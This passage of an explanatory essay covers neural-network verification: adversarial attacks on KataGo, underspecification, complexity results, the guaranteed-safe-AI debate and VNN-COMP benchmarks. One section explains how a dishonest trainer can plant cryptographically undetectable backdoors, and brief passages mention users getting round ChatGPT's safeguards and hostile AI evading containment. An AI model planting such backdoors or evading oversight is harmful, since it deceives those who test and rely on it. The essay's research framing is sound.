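| KataGo in 2022, before the ring defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, same defence with more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
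| After nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings except the gift attack, which was new. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Pelrine also learned this attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

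The defences made attacks require more computing power, and they worked well against any attacker that was not trained further. But further training, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, raised the ring attacker's win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to as much as 92%. The variants of the ring look much alike to a person, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them, but training KataGo on some variants did not protect it against others. The vision transformer's losses show that convolution was not the cause of this weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

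A similar pattern has appeared outside games. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacking program looked for weak spots in a network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak spot by 96%, but a new attacking program then found a different one.

### What a failed search shows

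The 4% in the table comes from an attacker that stopped improving at that level after the equivalent of 1,401 days on one graphics processor. The last attacker in the series beat the same network in 42% of games, when KataGo was searching 16 times as many positions per move. On its own, the 4% result might have suggested that nine rounds of training had made KataGo nearly safe at 4,096 positions per move.

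A search that finds nothing shows only that the method used found no failure within its budget. The 3/N rule does not apply, because the inputs an attack tries are not independent draws from a known distribution. There is also no general formula for the chance that a better attack exists. A failed search is more reassuring if the same method has found failures in many similar networks, but that reassurance rests on the method's track record, and a new defence may stop the method from finding a fault without removing it.

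This has happened often with image classifiers. According to *Position* (2025), defences tend to counter specific attacks and rarely resist others, so researchers keep breaking them with new ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who recommend adapting attacks to the defence, using several different kinds, and checking that each has converged. These precautions are sensible, but convergence doesn't rule out further failures, since the stalled Go attacker had also levelled off. Showing that no adversarial example exists near an input requires a proof.

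### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with equally good test scores have often learned different things. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

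One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case numbers determine only that difference. It is 0.3 per day both for β = 0.5 and D = 5 and for β = 0.35 and D = 20, so the two settings fit the early data equally well. But the epidemic peaks with 23% of the population infected at once in the first case and 58% in the second.

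D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the seed for the random choices made during training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. On average, two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the images in a collection that shows objects in unusual settings.

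Many different functions can get the same test score. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and there are about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which of them a network with 75.9% accuracy gets wrong. Even a perfect score would determine the network's answers only on those 50,000 images. Ordinary training would never produce most of the functions that fit a given score, so the count alone does not prove a practical problem. The 50 copies do prove one, and so do the addition-checking transformers, some of which were faulty although all passed validation.

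Recent speech recognisers show the same effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times with different seeds. The error rates were within 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. A developer who chose the version with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst on the other collection.

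When Ginjala and colleagues used a larger and more varied training set, the seed had less influence on the differences in error rate between demographic groups, but it still had some. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while small ones do not. The models agreed least on rare words, about which the training data give the least information. Networks that agree can still be wrong, as when several independently developed Go programs turned out to share KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups of stones.

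### Faults that someone has hidden

The faults described so far arose by accident. Someone who plants a fault on purpose can hide it much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. Security researchers call this kind of hidden mechanism a backdoor.

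Their theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the altered classifier from the original. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

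The proof relies on digital signatures, which cryptographers can build from one-way functions. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The hidden behaviour starts only when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the key would have forged one. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test can do this, whether it tries inputs at random or searches for them deliberately.

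Someone who reads the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature check. Goldwasser and her co-authors prove a stronger result for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient method can then detect the backdoor, even with the complete weights and training data, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Their proof does not cover deep networks in which gradient descent adjusts every layer.

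The theorem shows that a network can pass every efficient test of its behaviour and still be faulty, but not that honest training produces such faults. Anyone can search for an ordinary adversarial example and use it, whereas a planted one requires the key. Much smaller changes to the input can also trigger a planted fault. The accidental faults in KataGo took a moderate amount of computing to find. But researchers know only about the accidental faults their searches could find, so these cases are weak evidence of how many harder-to-find ones exist.

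How an attacker plants a fault also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the network a secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule to similar accuracy. The defender still has to obtain those examples, and the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that one exists. It does not cover the 2022 backdoors, which attackers plant through the random numbers or the weights.

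### Removing a fault without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

One example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, so that results wrap round to 0 after n − 1, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user can choose a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, which cancels out u. The probability that all three steps are correct is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new values of u and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 99% of the time, even if the program always fails when asked for x + y directly.

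The method works only if the errors are scattered at random. Suppose the imaginary adder that fails when a carry crosses five nines could also subtract, and the accountant used this method to check 437,218 + 562,782. Whatever u is, the last step again adds two numbers whose total ends in six zeros. About 90% of the repetitions would go wrong, like the accountant's original checks, so a majority vote would not help.

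For networks trained on data, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make an assumption about the right answers, for example that they are close to a linear function of the input, but not about where the faults are. To get a clean answer for an input x, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x, runs the network on both, and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary random input, so a fault that affects only rare inputs will seldom affect the outputs, even if an attacker has corrupted everything near x.

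This method turns good average behaviour, which random tests can check, into a guarantee for every input, including one that an attacker chooses. The number of times the network must be run does not grow with the number of input variables, but the error can grow in proportion to that number. Similar results hold for answers close to a polynomial, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The guarantee holds only if the assumption about the right answers is true. That assumption may be reasonable for some numerical predictions, but nobody has a comparably simple description of the right labels for photographs.

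## Theory: what a proof needs and what it costs

Proving a network correct requires a specification, a set of inputs, an exact model of the computation, and an argument short enough to find and check. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes formal verification of any system as starting from a mathematical model and a property to check, so people have to write both before they can run a verifier.

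An exact model of a running network must include rounding, even though anyone who has the weights can write down the function. Mathematicians usually treat weights as real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after nearly every operation. As the 36-parameter adder showed, that difference can decide whether a network works. A verifier may round too. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an influential early verifier that reasons about real numbers but calculates in double precision. The verifier regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and corrected it above a threshold, but the paper left firmer guarantees to later work.

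### Writing down what "correct" means

Addition is the best case, because a network that always outputs a + b has nothing left to get wrong.

Collision avoidance is harder because nobody has a formula for the best advice in every encounter. ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft that advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace a large table of scores. People can still state rules that good advice should obey, and Katz and colleagues tested ten. Under one rule, a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, directly ahead and approaching fast. They proved that all 42 networks they checked against this rule obey it.

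Rules like these can be wrong as well as incomplete. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of 36 networks, 35 broke it, but the violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A third rule exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. A network could obey all ten rules and still give advice that led to a collision. Proving that this can't happen would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

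For photographs, researchers settle for local robustness. Katz and colleagues require only that the label stay the same near a chosen input, so a network that calls every image a cat passes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin exclude that network by requiring the correct label, but a person then has to label each photograph first. The property also can't hold around every possible image, because two almost identical images get different labels wherever a classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog".

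People want to prove statements like "if the image shows a pedestrian, the network detects it". *CAMUS* (2019) explains that this requires a formal account of which arrays of pixels contain pedestrians, and where. Anyone who could extract that information from an image without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which starts from car-safety standards, similarly argues that one can define a pedestrian through other concepts, but that those have no complete definition either.

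This problem has two partial solutions. A simulator sets the positions of its pedestrians, so *CAMUS* proposes including the simulator in the property to be proved. The proof would then cover only simulated pedestrians. *VERIFAI* (2019), which calls a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible", specifies the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. A requirement such as "stay two metres from every pedestrian" is easy to formalise because it refers to positions on a road. But the proof then depends on a model of how roads and people appear in images.

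"This answer is harmless" is harder still. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, including what the listener does with it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. It is also unclear whether some borderline cases count as harm. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

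### What programmers give a proof to work with

Ordinary software is also difficult to verify. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel controls memory and hardware for all other programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, estimated that it took about 20 person-years, including 11 on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and assumes that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code are correct.

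Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), recalls that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attackers targeted real systems containing these components, including a manned helicopter.

Klein's team could do this because people had designed the kernel, and with a proof in mind. Its functions have stated purposes, and its programmers could supply invariants, statements that stay true at every step, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". In schoolbook addition, one invariant is that after any number of places, the carry followed by the digits written so far equals the sum of the parts of the numbers already added. A proof can show that each step preserves an invariant without listing the cases.

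Trained weights don't come with modules or invariants, because gradient descent is guided only by the loss. Quirke and colleagues had to search for the parts of their adders that handle carries, and the parts they found did not explain everything the networks did. Without modules or invariants, the obvious proof checks every on-off combination of the units. Each ACAS Xu network is tiny compared with seL4, but its 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

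### Why the worst case is hard

A cleverer method might avoid most of those combinations. But Katz and colleagues showed how to encode a notoriously hard puzzle in a network, which is a reason to doubt that any method can always do so.

The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a long list, where each condition has the form "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". A proposed choice is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every list. A problem is called NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and a fast method for it would also give a fast method for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast method.

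Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition above fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. In that case the unit

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1, and in the seven other cases it outputs 0. One ReLU can therefore act as a penalty for breaking one condition.

A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude them, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these units let through values they should reject. Their repair is

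ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)

This is the distance between x and ½. For inputs from 0 to 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.

Now let a network add up these distances for all n inputs and subtract the penalty for every condition. The distances total at most n/2, and the penalties can only lower the result. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and no condition fails. In other words, the claim

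for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below n/2

is true if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could settle all such claims quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly. The network is also very plain, with one hidden layer and two units per variable plus one per condition.

Simplifying the network in other ways helps little. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays hard even when every weight is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is also hard for narrow networks, by encoding a list of true-or-false choices in the base-4 digits of one input.

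The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, a network without nonlinear units gives a linear-programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Fixing which ReLUs are on also gives a linear-programming problem. If the number of ReLUs stays constant while the rest of the network grows, trying every on/off combination takes polynomial time.

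Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. The opposite problem, deciding that none exists, is in the class co-NP, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying several forms of robustness is among the hardest problems in that class. Most theorists believe that in any proof system, some true claims of this kind have only extremely long proofs, which would be impractical to write down or check even if we knew how to find them.

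Transformers can be harder to verify. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which read a whole sequence and give a verdict, as a spam filter might. They ask whether any sequence makes a given encoder output 1. Proving that a filter never accepts a certain kind of message means showing that no such sequence exists.

| Network and inputs | Difficulty of finding out whether some input gives the stated output |
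|---|---|
| ReLU network, fixed number of ReLUs | efficient |
| ReLU network, any number of ReLUs | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, at most n tokens, cost measured against n | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, at most n tokens, cost measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder, any length, fixed-width arithmetic | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer encoder, any length, unlimited precision | undecidable |

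NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. Its hardest problems provably have no efficient method, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer correctly for every such transformer, however long it runs. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

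Real language models use fixed-width arithmetic and limit the length of their inputs, so the undecidability result does not apply to them. Trying every input would in principle settle any question about their outputs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens.

### What hardness means for one network

All these results concern whole families of networks. For ReLU networks, they imply that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every member of the family if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. They don't establish how hard any particular network is to verify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' card-number checker, for example, has a manageable proof despite its vast number of possible inputs.

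Trained networks can also be much easier to verify than the worst case. To prove the rule about an approaching aircraft, Katz and colleagues' program split the problem into cases about 1,240 times per network on average, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. But it ran out of time on four of the 45 networks when checking another rule, so training does not guarantee an easy proof.

The hardness proofs use artificial networks built from logical formulas. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) builds 96 such networks to test verifiers. The theorems don't establish how often gradient descent produces comparable networks. They also don't rule out sound verifiers that sometimes return "don't know", as Sälzer and colleagues say explicitly of their undecidability result. Another option, which some researchers propose for advanced AI, is to build only systems that are easy to verify.

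### Proof as a standard for advanced AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human expert. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the plan as building simple sensors, chips and memory devices that are proved to meet their specifications, then combining them into larger verified systems. In important places, neural networks would be replaced by ordinary verified software, which AI could write or extract from a trained network.

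In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which an automated method turned a network that had learned to add into Python code. Researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds correctly for all numbers. This proof would make a system safe to use if engineers ran the code and discarded the network, but it would not certify the network itself. Tegmark wants the law to forbid AGI without quantitative safety bounds, much as it forbids selling drugs without them.

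Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of the AI system's outputs. At the weak end of their scale it is an opaque simulator that someone has trained. Stronger kinds include causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics.
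- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. It ranges from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people might want.
- A verifier provides the assurance, which ranges from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read.

The world model is included because people mostly care about outcomes, and a specification of inputs and outputs can't rule out an injury that might follow from a sentence the network produces. Any guarantee is relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% after a thousand steps but only 37% after a million.

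They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Andrew Dickson draws the opposite lesson from structural engineering in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post from August 2024. Engineers use models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and nobody regards those models as proofs that it will stand. Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the craft would land. By one analysis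 Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

The other objections concern what the models would have to contain. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state that nobody can collect. Finally, a proof about a machine's design does not establish that a physical machine matches the design, or that a chatbot reached over the internet is the one the proof covers.

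One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a claim nobody made, since the proposal was for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That is much easier to specify, and for a fixed list of sequences it comes close to comparing strings of letters. But Dalrymple and colleagues include both this narrow version and a broad one. Their worked example requires rejecting any sequence that could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. Dickson's argument is strong against the broad version but mostly doesn't apply to the narrow one. The critical talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* puts the broad version about a thousand years of microbiology away.

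Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument shows only that such a model could exist inside a machine, but a guarantee needs one that people have reason to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for each. This approach is sound, but if the set is very broad, the system may be unable to do anything useful.

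*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic summary of it together, so that a verifier can work on the summary. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such summaries, but presents the complete system as a goal.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that people do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable and known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter accepted that a program can carry a proof of its own behaviour, but asked how anyone would specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That would require a list of every way the rest of the world can break. Omohundro then described a narrower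 aim of building software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets, so that hostile AI systems cannot break in. Someone replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

The two sides agreed more by the end of the exchange than at the start. Verified infrastructure is a realistic target because engineers can state what a chip or firewall must do. Neither side offered a specification of good behaviour for a general-purpose AI system.

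### What has changed since AI began writing proofs

Dickson expected AI to help mainly with finding proofs. He thought it would give major help with models and specifications only once it was superhuman, which would be too late to matter. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and that forecast has held up.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has had to adapt to this progress. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple began, originally set out to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. One part would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the task. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled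 this part because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the same abilities.

The agency moved the £18 million saved to open-source tools that let groups of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, concedes in a thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

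ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and its longer-term aims still include energy grids and clinical trials. But it has moved its practical work to production software and hardware, where Dickson's objections are weakest. People can write specifications for these systems, and seL4 had already shown that proofs about them are worth having, so the obstacle was the labour, which AI can reduce.

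As proofs become easier to produce, the other requirements matter more. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, because people will still have to understand and check them. A proof must also apply to the system that is actually running, which Ammann lists among the programme's open problems and Dickson listed among the objections. Even a better prover cannot find a short proof of a claim about a trained network if every proof of that claim is astronomically long.

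AI provers may therefore do more to replace networks than to verify them. If a task has an exact specification, an AI system can write ordinary code and prove it correct, so nobody needs to train a network for it. Networks are most useful for tasks that have no exact specification, such as recognising pedestrians.

Some control tasks fall in between. A network may control a power grid better than hand-written rules, for example, and engineers can formalise the property "the grid stays stable". For such tasks, Ammann's programme is interested in certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. One kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. A second network can learn a candidate, but a verifier then has to prove that the candidate falls from every state in the stated set.

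## Automated proofs about trained networks

Most verifiers first search for an input that violates the property. If they find none, they try to prove the property by calculating bounds on the network's outputs.

### Bounds and cases

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the main techniques:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let the property be that y is at most 1. The property is true because the network computes the absolute value of x.

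Interval arithmetic, the technique that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because the calculation allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting the problem into cases removes this impossible combination. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the same argument works with the two ReLUs swapped. The two cases cover every x, which proves the property.

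A verifier can also avoid the split by tracking how each quantity depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the same reason, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

The same idea works for any ReLU. If its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

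λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. A method called CROWN replaces every ReLU that might switch with such a pair of lines. It then works backwards from the output until the output lies between two linear functions of the network's inputs. The largest value of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input simply goes to one end of its range. Researchers call this family of methods bound propagation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that a refinement, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound it can.

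Sometimes even the best slopes are not enough. Take

t = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

on the same inputs, and suppose the property is that t is at most 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives t ≤ 1, and linear bounds with the best slope (λ = ¼) give t ≤ 0.75, so neither proves the property. Now split at x = 0. For negative x both ReLUs are off and t is 0. For positive x the first ReLU outputs exactly x, and a slope of ½ for the second gives t ≤ x − ½(2x − 1) = ½. One split and a new set of bounds have proved the property.

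*Branch and bound* automates this procedure. The program computes bounds and, if they are too loose, splits the problem by fixing one ReLU as on or off, or by cutting the input region. It computes bounds for each part, discards the parts it has proved, and splits the rest again. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds the conditions from each split into the bound calculation, using extra variables called β. It therefore doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for every case, and a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of cases at once.

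A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. Bound propagation is sound, at least in theory, because its limits always contain the network's true outputs, but it may return "unknown". A verifier is *complete* if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear in each case where every ReLU is fixed. Since the problem is NP-complete, the number of cases can grow exponentially, and complete verifiers often run out of time in practice.

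### The aircraft networks, then and now

Katz and colleagues ran the first large test of such methods in 2017, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each network has five inputs describing two aircraft, six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

The queries from that study are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. The competition uses 186 queries, which cover four rules on all 45 networks and six rules on one network each. In July 2026, with a time limit of 116 seconds per query, three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting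 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 queries on the list.

Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but splitting also matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, settled only 92 of the 186. These networks are unusually easy to split because they have only five inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 smaller boxes, whereas halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph would give 2³⁰⁷².

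The 2026 competition added 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, which generally means that raising an input never moves an output the wrong way. Four of the five verifiers that attempted these queries found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why the advice should be monotonic, so the violations may be harmless. Even so, networks that obey most of their original rules can break every rule in a new set.

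### What verifiers can settle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 16 regular sets of queries and nine extended ones. Eight teams submitted verifiers, and one team withdrew. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in each of the four previous years.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools. The competition now had 24 regular and six extended sets, with 3,618 queries about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also settled all 245 extended queries. These shares are weak evidence about verification problems in general, because participants proposed many of the sets and voted on which would count as regular. Also, nearly a third of the regular queries concern very small sentence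 classifiers, and without those queries its share of regular queries falls to 91%. SuperSimple settled 1,551 regular queries, almost half, using just an attack and a single round of linear bounds.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the regular sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | rules for good advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
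| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | rewording keeps the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | the drone settles | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | physical limits nearly hold | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
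| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries unsettled. Those queries are hard partly because the benchmark's proposers removed any that an attack or simple linear bounds could settle. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and a verifier has to bound each kind above and below with linear functions.

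A better guide to a query's difficulty is how much the network's behaviour varies within the set of allowed inputs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of difficulty with the queries on which verifiers timed out. One measure was the share of units that could switch on or off within the allowed inputs. A high share had little effect on timeouts when the network's decision was sensitive to only a few inputs, but timeouts became more common when the sensitivity was spread over many.

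A proof about one of the sentence classifiers does not cover the language model that supplies its input. These classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

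The drone controller comes with a Lyapunov function as its certificate of stability. α,β-CROWN and one other verifier settled all 80 queries about it, while the other verifiers proved none. The model of the drone's motion is a small network trained to approximate the real equations. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, which must be shown separately to be close enough to a real drone.

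The other verifier was Vibecheck, which finished second overall, with 3,108 regular queries settled and no answers marked wrong. Two researchers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. AI has thus reduced the work of building a verifier as well as that of writing proofs about ordinary software. Vibecheck nearly matches the best older verifier but leaves much the same kinds of query unsettled.

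### Larger networks and new designs

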